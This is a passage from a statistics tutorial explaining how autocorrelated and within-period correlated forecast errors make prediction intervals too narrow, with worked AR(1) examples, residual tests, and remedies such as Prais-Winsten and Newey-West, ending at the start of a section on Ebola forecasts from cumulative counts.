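# How ignored correlation between errors makes forecast intervals too narrow

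## What a prediction interval promises and how correlated errors break the promise

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, a museum might forecast 200 visitors tomorrow with a 95% prediction interval of 160 to 240, and its manager can use that range to decide how many guards to call in. Forecasters also give prediction intervals for disease cases, economic growth, birth rates, vote shares, trading losses and electricity demand.

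To get the width right, a forecaster has to know how large the errors usually are and whether they are correlated. Correlation is easier to overlook because most textbook formulas treat each error as independent of the others, but real errors are often correlated. A forecast that was too low last year tends to be too low again this year, and whatever upset the forecast for one region has often upset the forecasts for its neighbors too. Forecasters who ignore this usually end up with intervals that are too narrow, and their "95%" ranges can miss far more often than one time in twenty.

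### Errors, intervals and coverage

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, attaches two labels to every error: the date of the forecast and the horizon, meaning the number of periods ahead. Both matter, since nearly every method makes larger errors at longer horizons. The standard interval is then

forecast ± z × (standard deviation of the error at that horizon)

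where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.28 for an 80% interval, provided that the errors follow a normal distribution. A textbook section, *3.5 Prediction intervals*, works this through for the Dow Jones index. The last value is 3830, the "naive" method forecasts no change, and the past one-step errors of that method have a standard deviation of 22. The 95% interval for the next value is therefore 3830 ± 1.96 × 22, or 3787 to 3873.

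Some authors call a prediction interval a confidence interval, which can confuse readers. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown parameter, such as a long-run average. Suppose a series varies around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 10, and the forecaster has 100 independent observations. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±2. The 95% prediction interval for the next observation is ±1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/100), or about ±20. The 1 under the root represents the new observation's own error, and the 1/100 represents uncertainty about the mean, which is the only part that more data reduces.

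The 95% is the interval's nominal level. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and an outcome that falls outside is a miss. A forecaster is well calibrated when coverage matches the nominal level. Checking this requires many forecasts, which should come from many different periods. Forecasts for a hundred towns in a single freak winter may all miss together, in which case they amount to little more than one test.

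The choice of data for the check also matters. An in-sample test compares the fitted model with the observations used to fit it, and the differences are called residuals. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster holds back some later data, forecasts them, and then compares the forecasts with the actual values. Chatfield stresses that residuals are not true forecasting errors, because the forecaster has already used all the data to choose the parameters. Out-of-sample errors typically have a larger variance, sometimes much larger.

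A prediction interval can look well calibrated on the data used to fit the model and still miss too many later observations. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined prediction intervals (despite its title) for the 1,001 series in the M-competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share during model fitting, but much higher in forecasting for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

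Residuals can still be useful. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, built forecast distributions from both kinds of error on 14,407 monthly series, and the in-sample versions scored better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and method. But they first rescaled the residuals using each model's own estimate of how uncertainty grows with the horizon, so the distributions took their shape from the residuals without relying on the residuals' original size.

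### Errors that go together

Autocorrelation, also called serial correlation, is correlation between the errors of one series at different times. For example, if each day's temperature forecast is the average for that date, the forecasts will be too low for days in a row during a warm spell. So if Monday's forecast was too low, Tuesday's probably will be too.

The simplest model of this has AR(1) errors, where AR stands for autoregressive. Each error is a fixed fraction φ of the last one plus a new, independent shock:

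e_t = φ × e_(t−1) + u_t

If a commuter train's driver makes up half of any delay between one station and the next, φ is 0.5. A train that is eight minutes late at one station will then be about four minutes late at the next and two at the one after, plus any new delays along the way.

Within-period correlation is correlation between errors that belong to the same period. A company with ten ice-cream kiosks in one city forecasts Saturday's sales for each of them, it rains, and all ten forecasts are too high. The errors on one Saturday may be unrelated to those on the next, but the ten errors on the rainy Saturday still add up in the forecast of that day's total.

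### The variance of a sum

Both kinds of correlation do their damage through one identity. Take two errors, A and B, each with mean zero. The square of their sum is A² + B² + 2AB, and averaging each term gives

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B)

For more than two errors, the variance of the sum is likewise the sum of all the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. Independent errors have zero covariance, so people who assume independence add only the variances.

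Now suppose A and B each have variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. A forecaster who assumed independence would calculate a variance of 2 and give a 95% interval of ±2.77 instead of ±3.39. That interval would contain the outcome only about 89% of the time. The calculation is the same whether A and B are the errors for two successive years in one country or for two countries in one year.

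The drop in coverage from 95% to 89% gets larger with more errors, because the number of pairs grows far faster than the number of errors. Two errors make one pair, and ten make 45. If the ten kiosks each have an error variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the total error is 10 + 2 × 45 × 0.5 = 55, instead of the 10 that independence would give. The nominal 95% interval then covers the actual total about 60% of the time.

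Correlation does a little less damage over ten successive periods, because correlation in time usually fades with distance. In the Dow Jones example, the naive forecast's error ten steps ahead is the sum of ten one-step changes. The textbook therefore multiplies the one-step standard deviation of 22 by √10, which gives an interval of about 3830 ± 136. As the textbook notes, this is correct only if the changes are uncorrelated. Suppose, for illustration only, that neighbouring changes had a correlation of 0.5, changes two steps apart 0.25, and so on, halving with each step. The variance of the sum would then be 26 times that of one change instead of ten times, and the interval would have to be ±220. The ±136 interval would contain the actual value only about 78% of the time.

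Positive correlation between errors reduces the uncertainty of a difference, because the covariance enters with a minus sign. Suppose A and B are the errors in the forecast sales of two kiosks, and the company wants to know only which will sell more. The variance of A − B is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, whereas assuming independence would give 2 and make the interval too wide. If the correlation is negative, assuming independence makes the interval too wide for a sum and too narrow for a difference. Sums with positively correlated errors are the common case in practice, since forecasts often accumulate growth or add regions into national totals.

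Chatfield points out that a company with a separate 95% interval for each month of next year does not yet know the chance that at least one month will fall outside its interval. That chance is 46% (1 − 0.95^12) if the errors are independent, but 5% if they are perfectly correlated and equal in size, in which case all twelve months miss together. Each interval has 95% coverage in both cases, so coverage alone cannot show whether misses come in clusters. Bank supervisors care a great deal about clusters and have separate tests for them.

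### Which variance the forecast needs

Much of the confusion about correlated errors comes from the word "variance", which can refer to three different quantities when errors are autocorrelated. The shock variance is the variance of the new part of the error alone, u_t in the formula above. The total error variance is the variance of the whole error e_t, including what carries over from earlier periods. The long-run variance is the total error variance plus the covariances of one error with all earlier and later ones. For AR(1) errors with φ = 0.5 and a shock variance of 1, the total error variance is about 1.33 and the long-run variance is 4.

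| Variance | Value | Forecast that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Shock variance | 1 | The next period, when the forecaster knows φ and the current error |
| Total error variance | 1.33 | A single period far ahead |
| Long-run variance | 4 (per period) | A total or an average over many periods |

For a single period at an intermediate distance, the answer lies between the first two rows. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* gives the general rule for models of this family, which is to multiply the shock variance by a sum of squared weights, with one more weight for each further step. In this example the sum is 1 at the first step, 1.25 at the second and 1.31 at the third, and it approaches 1.33 as the steps continue. A forecaster who uses the shock variance at every horizon will have intervals that are too narrow from the second step onward.

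This resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature over whether ignored correlation makes prediction intervals too narrow or too wide. In OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model*, part of a standard forecasting textbook, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos warn that regression models often leave autocorrelated residuals, and that forecasts from such a model "will usually have larger prediction intervals than they need to".

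Ignoring autocorrelation can make the interval for the next period too wide and the interval for a total over many periods far too narrow. A forecaster who ignores it uses the total error variance of 1.33, although using the current error to predict the next one would cut the variance to 1. The interval for the next period is therefore about 15% wider than necessary. If the same forecaster adds up fifty variances of 1.33 to get the variance for the total of the next fifty periods, the correct variance is about three times as large, and the nominal 95% interval will cover the actual total only about 75% of the time.

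### Three routes to a narrow interval

All this assumes that the forecaster has the right total error variance, but fitting the model often makes the estimate too small. Autocorrelated errors stay on one side of the truth for long stretches, which look much like a higher level or a steeper slope, so the fitted curve bends toward the errors. The residuals are then only the quick scatter around the curve, and their small standard deviation goes into the interval formula. The slow movement still adds to the uncertainty about the future, but the formula leaves it out. The underestimate is worse with flexible curves and short records.

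Ignoring correlation can also make parameters look more precisely estimated than they are. In the example of the constant mean, the 1/100 under the root is correct for 100 independent observations. If neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, fading as before, the 100 carry about as much information about the mean as 33 independent ones, so their effective sample size is about 33. The confidence interval for the mean should then be ±3.4, not ±2. The prediction interval for the next observation hardly changes, because the observation's own error dominates it. The problem is more serious for a trend line, because the forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the number of periods ahead. Decades ahead, error in the slope may account for most of the uncertainty.

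Finally, forecasters can leave out covariances when they add up errors, usually to combine monthly forecasts into a yearly one or regional forecasts into a national one. They can simply add the point forecasts, but the intervals are harder because the forecast errors are correlated, as OTexts' *12.5 Prediction intervals for aggregates* explains. Monthly errors are correlated even if each month's shock is independent of the last, because a shock that shifts the level of the series in the first month still affects the sixth.

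The textbook's remedy is simulation. For Australian gas production, it draws 10,000 possible versions of the next six months from the fitted model, adds up each version, and takes the interval from the 10,000 totals. The monthly point forecasts sum to 281.8 and the simulated totals average 281.7, so simulation barely changes the centre. The 95% interval runs from 254.1 to 311.4. However many versions are drawn, the interval reflects only the correlation that the model contains.

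### Other reasons for narrow intervals

Ignored correlation is one of several possible reasons why an interval misses too often. For example, Hyndman's blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may cover only 71% to 87% of outcomes. (Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast.) The figures come from *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002), and Hyndman says they measure actual coverage on hold-out samples.

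The intervals missed 13% to 29% of the time, when they should have missed 5% of the time. If the errors were normal, their true standard deviation was about 1.3 to 1.85 times the stated one.

Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty: the random error term, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past will continue into the future. Forecasters generally count only the random error. The list doesn't mention correlation, but it can fall under the choice of model, since a model with independent errors is the wrong model for a series with correlated ones. The 71% to 87% range reflects the combined effect of everything left out, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a measure of the effect of correlation alone.

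Parameter uncertainty is the easiest of the four to quantify. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, a series that moves each period by a constant amount plus a random shock. He simulates 50 observations and forecasts 40 steps ahead. If the drift is known, the standard deviation of the forecast error grows as √h, where h is the horizon. Estimating the drift from T observations changes this to √(h(1 + h/T)), which makes the interval about a third wider at 40 steps. A nominal 95% interval that ignores this uncertainty covers only about 86% of outcomes at that horizon. The shocks are independent, but the error in the estimated drift is the same at each of the 40 steps, so the drift errors have a correlation of one. By the variance-of-a-sum identity, their covariances add to the variance of the forecast error.

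Chatfield thought uncertainty about a model's parameters mattered fairly little, at least with more than about 50 observations, and worried more about the choice of model. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016), by the statistician Peter Ellis, reports a simulation that supports this view. Ellis generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past shocks. He fitted models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. When he specified the form of the ARIMA model and the software only had to estimate the parameters, coverage fell just short of the nominal 80% and 95%. When the software also had to choose the form, coverage was noticeably worse, and it declined further as the horizon grew. This was still an easy test, because the series did come from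 an ARIMA model and that model never changed.

*Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) quotes a list from Chatfield's earlier work that also includes outliers and errors that are not normally distributed. Newer methods also have calibration problems. Time-series foundation models are large neural networks that forecast series they were never trained on. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a test by Adler and colleagues of five such models on six public datasets, in which calibration error grew with forecast length.

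## An average and a trend line fitted to autocorrelated data

Whoever generates an artificial series knows its true errors and can calculate exactly how wrong an interval is. Suppose a computer generates 20 yearly values that vary around a constant level, with normally distributed AR(1) errors, φ = 0.6 and a total error variance of 1. A forecaster who sees only these values, and believes the errors are independent, uses their average as the forecast for every later year and puts a textbook 95% interval around it.

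How often the interval misses the outcome depends on what is being forecast. With the same data and the same mistaken assumption, the interval for one value in the distant future contains the outcome about 91% of the time, but the interval for the average of the next 20 values contains it only about 67% of the time.

### The variance of the average

The first step is to find the covariance between errors in different years. Take the AR(1) formula, e_t = φ × e_(t−1) + u_t, multiply both sides by e_(t−1) and average. The new shock has nothing to do with last year's error, so its term averages to zero, and what remains is φ times the total error variance. Each further year of distance brings in another factor of φ. With a total error variance of 1, errors k years apart therefore have a covariance of φ^k, which is 0.6 for neighbouring years, 0.36 for years two apart and 0.22 for years three apart.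 (Squaring the formula instead gives 1 = φ² + shock variance, so the shock variance here is 0.64.)

A series of n values contains n − 1 pairs of neighbours, n − 2 pairs two years apart, and so on, so the identity for the variance of a sum gives

Var(sum) = n + 2B, where B = (n − 1)φ + (n − 2)φ² + … + φ^(n−1)

Subtracting φB from B cancels most of the terms and leaves (1 − φ)B = nφ − (φ + φ² + … + φ^n). The part in brackets is a geometric series that adds up to φ(1 − φ^n)/(1 − φ), so

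B = φ[n(1 − φ) − (1 − φ^n)] / (1 − φ)²

*T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) gives the same expression. For n = 20 and φ = 0.6, B is 26.25, and the variance of the sum is 72.5 instead of 20. Dividing by n² = 400 gives a variance of 0.181 for the average. A forecaster who assumes independence would calculate 1/20, or 0.05.

An average of independent values would have a variance of 0.181 if there were 1/0.181 = 5.5 of them. The effective sample size of the 20 values is therefore about five and a half. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on computer simulations of fluid flow, uses the general formula, which works for any pattern of autocorrelation:

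effective n = n / (1 + 2 × the sum over k of (1 − k/n) × ρ_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between errors k steps apart. For AR(1) errors in a long series, B is close to nφ/(1 − φ), and the formula shrinks to the version that most people remember:

effective n = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

This gives 5 in the example, close to the exact 5.5. It is less accurate when φ is high and the series short. With φ = 0.9, the short formula reduces the 20 values to about one, while the exact answer is 1.8. (At φ = 1 the errors become a random walk and no longer have a fixed total variance, a case that matters for technology costs.)

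### Why the residual variance comes out too small

The forecaster doesn't know that the total error variance is 1 and has to estimate it from the scatter around the average. The usual estimate, s², adds up the squared residuals and divides by n − 1. Since the average of the sample differs from the true level by the average of the errors, ē, the sum of squared residuals equals the sum of the squared errors minus n × ē². On average, the first part is n and the second is n times the variance just calculated. So

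average of s² = n × (1 − Var(average)) / (n − 1)

If the errors are independent, Var(average) is 1/n, and dividing by n − 1 exactly corrects for measuring deviations from the sample average instead of the true mean. In the example, Var(average) is 0.181, so s² averages 20 × 0.819/19 = 0.86 instead of the true variance of 1, because the sample average varies with the errors more than dividing by n − 1 allows for.

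Benhamou (2018), in *A few properties of sample variance*, derives the AR(1) version of this formula, but the final formula has a misprint. Its last denominator contains (1 − ρ²) instead of the (1 − ρ)² that the paper's own derivation leads to. As printed, the formula would give 0.85 here. The bias can also be written in terms of the effective sample size, because Var(average) is 1 divided by it. Zięba and Ramza (2011), in *Standard deviation of the mean of autocorrelated observations*, describe unbiased estimators of this kind for known autocorrelations and adapt them for cases where the autocorrelations must also be estimated from the data.

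### One distant value or the average of twenty

For one future value, the naive interval is ±1.96 × √(s² × (1 + 1/20)), or ±1.86 when s² is at its average of 0.86. The true forecast error combines the future value's own error, with a variance of 1, and the error in the estimated level, with a variance of 0.181. When the future value is far ahead, these two errors are practically uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 1.181 and the interval should be ±2.13. The naive interval extends 1.72 true standard deviations to each side and covers about 91% of outcomes.

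For the average of the next 20 values, the naive interval is ±1.96 × √(s² × (1/20 + 1/20)), or ±0.58. The past and future averages each have a variance of 0.181, not the 0.05 they would have if the errors were independent. They are also slightly correlated, because the last years of the sample adjoin the first years of the forecast, and this lowers the variance of their difference by 0.019, to 0.344. The interval should therefore be ±1.15, twice as wide as the naive one. The naive interval extends only 0.98 standard deviations to each side, so it contains the future average only 67% of the time.

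The low s² explains little of this. Even if the forecaster knew that the total error variance was 1, coverage would still be only 71% for the average of 20. The main cause is that correlated errors cancel less in an average. If the errors were independent, high years and low years would mostly offset each other. With φ = 0.6, high years come in runs and offset much less, so the naive formula understates the variance of the average. A single value is less affected because most of its uncertainty comes from its own error, and the forecaster has that error's variance nearly right.

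These percentages are calculated with s² fixed at its average. Because s² varies from one sample of 20 to the next, actual coverage is a bit lower still.

### The slope of a trend line

Now suppose the forecaster fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the observations. The weight of each year is c_t/S, where c_t is its distance from the middle of the series and S is the sum of all the c_t², which equals n(n² − 1)/12, or 665 for 20 years. The error in the slope is the same weighted sum of the errors, so

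Var(slope) = (1/S²) × the sum over all i and j of c_i × c_j × φ^|i−j|

With independent errors, only the terms with i = j are nonzero, and the variance is 1/665, or 0.0015. With φ = 0.6, the double sum is about 1,940 instead of 665, so the variance is 0.0044, or 2.9 times as large. As the series gets longer, this ratio approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 4, the same limit as for an average.

A line can also follow the errors more closely than a constant can. The expected sum of squared residuals is n − n × Var(average) − S × Var(slope), which is 20 − 3.63 − 2.92 = 13.46. Dividing by the usual n − 2 gives an average s² of only 0.75. The forecaster therefore reports a standard error of about 0.034 for the slope instead of the true 0.066. The nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true slope about 68% of the time.

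The course notes *Accounting for Autocorrelation* teach a common shortcut, which is to replace n with the effective sample size in the standard error formulas for both averages and slopes. With an effective sample size of 5 instead of 20, the slope's standard error doubles to 0.067, which is almost exactly right. This is partly luck, because the true ratio of standard errors for a slope over 20 years is 1.7, so a factor of 2 is too large, but the excess makes up for the low s². The shortcut also requires the true φ, which a forecaster with 20 observations doesn't have.

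In an extrapolation, the exact multiplier for the error in the slope is the distance from the middle of the series, which is d = h + (n − 1)/2 for a forecast h years past the end. Once h is large enough for the last errors to have faded, the variance of the forecast error is

1 + Var(average) + d² × Var(slope)

Twenty years ahead, d is 29.5 and the three terms are 1, 0.18 and 3.82. Their sum is 5.0, most of it from the slope. The naive formula, s² × (1 + 1/n + d²/S), gives 1.76.

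| Fitted to 20 values | What is forecast | Naive 95% interval | Interval needed | Coverage of the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | One distant value | ±1.86 | ±2.13 | 91% |
| Average | Average of the next 20 | ±0.58 | ±1.15 | 67% |
| Trend line | The value 20 years ahead | ±2.60 | ±4.38 | 76% |
| Trend line | Average of the next 20 | ±1.42 | ±2.78 | 68% |

So the interval for a single distant value is fairly reliable when the forecaster fits a constant, but not when they fit a trend line. Further out, the slope accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty, and coverage falls toward 68%, the coverage of the interval for the slope itself.

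### When ignored correlation does not narrow the interval

All these results depend on φ being positive. With φ = −0.6, a low year usually follows a high one, and errors cancel faster than independent ones would. The variance of the average of 20 values falls to 0.014. The naive interval for the average of the next 20 is ±0.63, when ±0.33 would be enough. Weekly delivery counts can be negatively correlated if whatever arrives too late for one week's count goes into the next. But *SiZer for time series* (2007), a paper on finding trends in noisy data, calls negatively correlated data rare in practice.

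With positive correlation, the exception that OTexts warns about is the interval for the next value, which can be too wide. In the 20-year example, a forecaster who knows φ can add 0.6 times the last year's deviation from the average to the forecast. The error variance is then 0.64 from the new shock plus 0.03 from the uncertain level, so the interval should be ±1.60 rather than the naive ±1.86.

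One way to correct a forecast is to add the last residual times ρ, the estimated correlation between neighbouring residuals. *Imputation of Counterfactual Outcomes when the Errors are Predictable* (Gonçalves and Ng, 2024) shows that in large samples this multiplies the one-step error variance by 1 − ρ², even if the errors are not AR(1). In the paper's simulation with 200 observations and φ = 0.8, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.05.

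The third exception is a long series. With 200 observations instead of 20, the sample average is close to the true level and s² is close to 1. The naive interval for one distant value then covers about 94.7% of outcomes, close to the intended 95%. But the naive interval for the average of the next 200 values still covers only about 67%, because the variance it uses is about four times too small, and collecting more data doesn't change that ratio.

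The coverage for single values is correct only on average. Suppose a forecaster with a very long series gives the same interval of ±1.96 every year. If this year's error is zero, next year's value has a 98.6% chance of falling inside. If this year's error is 2, the chance is only 83%. After a miss, the probability of another the next year is about one in four, compared with one in twenty overall. The intervals therefore lack conditional coverage, even though the miss rate over a century would look correct.

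Gonçalves and Ng calculate how long this effect lasts for φ = 0.8 when the last error was about 1.7 standard deviations below zero. Coverage of a nominal 95% interval is 84% one period ahead, 87% two periods ahead, and still only 93% five periods ahead. In a simulated case with a larger last error, about 2.7 standard deviations, coverage one period ahead was 40%, and the correction brought it back to 95%.

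### Looking for autocorrelation in the residuals

The simplest check is to plot the residuals in time order and look for long runs above or below zero. Independent errors change sign half the time, so a series of 20 should cross zero nine or ten times. AR(1) errors with φ = 0.6 change sign only about 30% of the time, or five or six times in 20 years.

An autocorrelation plot shows the estimated correlation between residuals k periods apart, for each lag k. The estimate is the sum of the products of those pairs of residuals, divided by the sum of all the squared residuals. Software usually adds a band at ±1.96/√n, which should contain about 95% of the bars if the errors are independent. For 20 observations the band is ±0.44, so only a strong correlation falls outside it.

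Three formal tests are in common use:

- **Durbin-Watson** adds up the squared differences between neighbouring residuals and divides by the sum of the squared residuals. The result lies between 0 and 4 and is roughly 2 × (1 − r₁), where r₁ is the correlation at lag one. A value near 2 therefore suggests no autocorrelation, and a value well below 2 suggests positive autocorrelation. The test looks only at lag one, and it is not valid if the regression uses past outcomes as predictors.
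- **Ljung-Box** combines several lags. It computes n(n + 2) × (r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + …) up to a chosen lag and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution, the distribution the total would roughly follow if there were no autocorrelation.
- **Breusch-Godfrey** runs a second regression, which tries to predict each residual from the original predictors and the last few residuals. The test statistic is n times the share of variance that this regression explains. It covers several lags and remains valid when past outcomes are among the predictors.

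All of these methods use residuals, which are less correlated than the underlying errors because the fitted line absorbs the errors' slow variation. Even when the errors are independent, residuals around an average must add up to zero, so a positive one has to be offset by negative ones elsewhere. This pushes the estimated correlation slightly below zero.

In the 20-year example, the expected sum of the products of neighbouring residuals around an average is about 7.8, and the expected sum of the squared residuals is about 16.4. The ratio is 0.48, so an estimate of φ will typically be near 0.48 when the true value is 0.6. Around a trend line the ratio is only 0.38, which is inside the ±0.44 band, so a forecaster who looks at the plot will often conclude that there is no autocorrelation to worry about. A trend line can also absorb almost all of a movement so slow that the whole record covers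 only part of it, as in economic growth over decades.

In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) measured how often the Durbin-Watson test detects autocorrelation. An interrupted time series is a record from before and after an event, such as the introduction of a new cleaning routine in a hospital. Analysts fit a line that may jump and change slope at the event. The team simulated 10,000 series with AR(1) errors for each of 800 combinations of length (6 to 100 observations), autocorrelation and effect size.

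With 48 observations and a true φ of 0.2, the test found autocorrelation in 7% of the series. It wrongly indicated none in 63% and was inconclusive in 30%, because the traditional tables leave a range of values that point to neither result. With 24 observations and a φ of 0.8, it found positive autocorrelation in only 26% of the series, and with fewer than 12 observations it never found any. These lines have four parameters, so they absorb more of the errors than a plain trend line would. Still, when the test finds no autocorrelation in a short series, that is no basis for assuming the errors are independent.

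### When a test chooses the method

Many analysts nevertheless use a Durbin-Watson test to choose their method. They keep ordinary least squares unless the test detects autocorrelation, in which case they switch to a method that allows for it. *The effect of a Durbin-Watson pretest on confidence intervals in regression* (Kabaila, Alhelli and colleagues, 2018) lists twelve textbooks and papers that propose this procedure.

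The test misses autocorrelation most often in samples where the residuals happen to look independent, and the forecaster then uses the narrow intervals for those samples. Kabaila and colleagues compared the two-step procedure with always allowing for autocorrelation, using the predictors from four real datasets on demand for chicken, demand for fish, ice cream consumption and Soviet defence spending. They computed exact cutoffs for the test, so it had no inconclusive zone. In all four cases, the two-step confidence interval had worse coverage than the interval that always allowed for autocorrelation.

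They don't treat this as a general rule, because the comparison depends on the predictors and on which coefficient is of interest. But it doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an analyst can run the same simulation before looking at them and use the results to choose a method. In the fish example, coverage of both intervals dropped substantially as φ approached 1, so skipping the test doesn't keep coverage from falling when errors are very persistent.

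### Generalised least squares and regression with ARMA errors

The older remedy is to transform the data so that the errors become independent. If the trend-line model holds in every period, subtracting φ times last period's equation from this period's gives

y_t − φ × y_(t−1) = a(1 − φ) + b(t − φ(t − 1)) + u_t

where a is the level and b the slope. Only the new shock u_t is left as the error, and shocks are independent. Ordinary least squares on the transformed data then gives valid standard errors. This is a form of generalised least squares. Since φ is unknown, the Cochrane-Orcutt procedure estimates it along the way:

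1. Fit the line by ordinary least squares and compute the residuals.
2. Regress each residual on the previous one. The coefficient is the estimate of φ.
3. Transform the data with this estimate and fit the line again.
4. Repeat with the new residuals until the estimate settles.

The first observation has no predecessor, so Cochrane-Orcutt drops it. The Prais-Winsten version keeps it, which is useful in a short series, and multiplies it by √(1 − φ²) so that its error has the same variance as the others.

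Regression with ARMA errors is more flexible because each error can depend on several past errors and several past shocks. The software estimates the line and the error pattern together. The analyst has to choose how many past errors and shocks to include, usually with a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters.

Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, give an example of how much the choice of method can matter. They analysed 155 months of hospital admissions for severe pneumonia among young children in Kilifi, Kenya, before and after a vaccine was introduced. The estimated reduction was 26% to 28% with every method. The 95% confidence interval was 11.5% to 39.8% with ordinary least squares and −2.2% to 47.0% with Prais-Winsten, which includes zero.

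The true effect is unknown in real data, so the team also simulated series of 20 to 300 observations in which each error depended on the last three shocks. They then counted how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect.

| Method | Mean coverage, all lengths | Mean coverage, 50 observations or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Prais-Winsten | 92.2% | 88.0% |
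| ARMA errors, pattern chosen by software | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| The true error pattern, coefficients estimated | 82.9% | 65.2% |
| Newey-West | 82.9% | 74.3% |

The fourth row is surprising because, in short series, an analyst who knew the right kind of error model got the worst intervals, while Prais-Winsten gave the best ones with the wrong model. The right model has three coefficients to estimate, while Prais-Winsten has one. Each extra coefficient lets the model fit more of the random variation in the sample, which biases the standard error downward and makes it more erratic. The usual formula doesn't account for either problem.

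Restricted maximum likelihood, a different way to estimate the error model, reduces the bias. It uses only combinations of the data that do not depend on where the line lies, so fitting the line distorts the estimate of φ less. In the simulations by Turner and colleagues, its estimates were always the closest to the true φ, though still too low in small samples. Combined with a larger multiplier to account for uncertainty in the standard error, it gave coverage above 95% in autocorrelated series of more than 30 observations.

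This makes real effects somewhat harder to detect. Bottomley and colleagues found that with 50 independent observations, a three-coefficient error model with this kind of correction detected the effect 33% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary least squares. Below about 12 observations, both teams recommend ordinary least squares without any correction, because the estimate of φ is so poor, and so often negative, that correcting with it does more harm than ignoring the problem. Even so, coverage remains below 95%.

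### Newey-West and what it leaves out

The Newey-West method doesn't change the fitted line and corrects only its standard errors. It estimates the covariances between residuals up to some maximum lag and adds them to the variance formula, with less weight on those at longer lags. Its advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to specify a model for the errors.

In short series, however, the correction is too small. A common rule sets the maximum lag at the fourth root of n, rounded down, which is 2 for 20 observations. The usual weights are then two-thirds for lag one and one-third for lag two. Even with the true correlations of 0.6 and 0.36, this multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 2 × (0.4 + 0.12) = 2.04, but the correct factor is 3.6. Using correlations estimated from residuals would make the multiplier even smaller. This is consistent with the 74.3% coverage in the table, which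 is worse than with no correction.

A more basic limit is that Newey-West standard errors measure only the uncertainty about the fitted average or slope, while a prediction interval also needs the uncertainty about future errors. Suppose the method gave the correct variance of the past average in the 20-year example, 0.181. A forecaster who added s²/20 for the average of the next 20 values would still treat the future errors as independent. Coverage would rise from 67% to about 89%, and the remaining shortfall would come mainly from the future errors.

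Prais-Winsten and ARMA models are more useful here because they estimate φ and the shock variance, which a forecaster can use to calculate the interval for any target. For a value h periods ahead, the forecast is the fitted line plus φ^h times the last residual, and the variance of the forecast error accumulates from the shocks over those h periods. For a total or an average, the forecaster also adds the covariances between the errors in different periods, or uses simulation.

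But these intervals are still too narrow when the estimate of φ is too low. With the typical estimates from the example, φ = 0.48 and a total error variance of 0.86, the correct formula for the average of the next 20 values gives coverage of about 88%. That is far better than 67%, but the miss rate is still more than twice the nominal rate.

Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, address the part of the narrowness that comes from treating estimated parameters as known. They simulated AR(1) series of 30 observations and computed nominal 90% intervals for the next value. The standard intervals contained that value less than 88% of the time. Using the ordinary regression formula, which allows for uncertainty in the coefficients and the variance, raised coverage to 89.4% even with φ = 0.9, one of the hardest cases.

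For longer horizons, they draw many sets of parameters plausible given the data and average the resulting forecast distributions. They apply this to annual economic growth in the United Kingdom and Spain, with models fitted to 1962–2001. If the fitted models were true, the standard 90% intervals for ten years ahead would cover 88.1% of outcomes for the United Kingdom and 85.0% for Spain. Intervals from the averaged distributions would cover 90.6% and 89.2%. In 2009, during the financial crisis, growth in both countries fell below the lower limit of even these wider intervals. Averaging over parameters allows for uncertainty about φ, but every set still belongs to the same AR(1) model.

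## Ebola forecasts fitted to cumulative case counts

The errors in the 20-year example were autocorrelated to begin with, but forecasters can also create autocorrelation by fitting a model to running totals of weekly counts. Many did this during the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 and caused more than 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths.

Forecasters had practical reasons for fitting their models to cumulative counts. The World Health Organization (WHO) published running totals, not daily counts. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2015) explains that these totals sometimes fell from one report to the next because cases were reclassified and reporting changed. When that happened, subtracting one total from the next would have given a negative number of new cases. Running totals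 also form a smooth curve, and a model that follows it closely looks convincing.

### Why running totals have correlated errors

Suppose each week's count has an independent error with a variance of 1. The total up to week 9 contains nine of these errors, and the total up to week 10 contains the same nine plus one new one. The covariance of the two totals is the variance of the part they share, which is 9. Their variances are 9 and 10, so their correlation is 9/√(9 × 10), or about 0.95.

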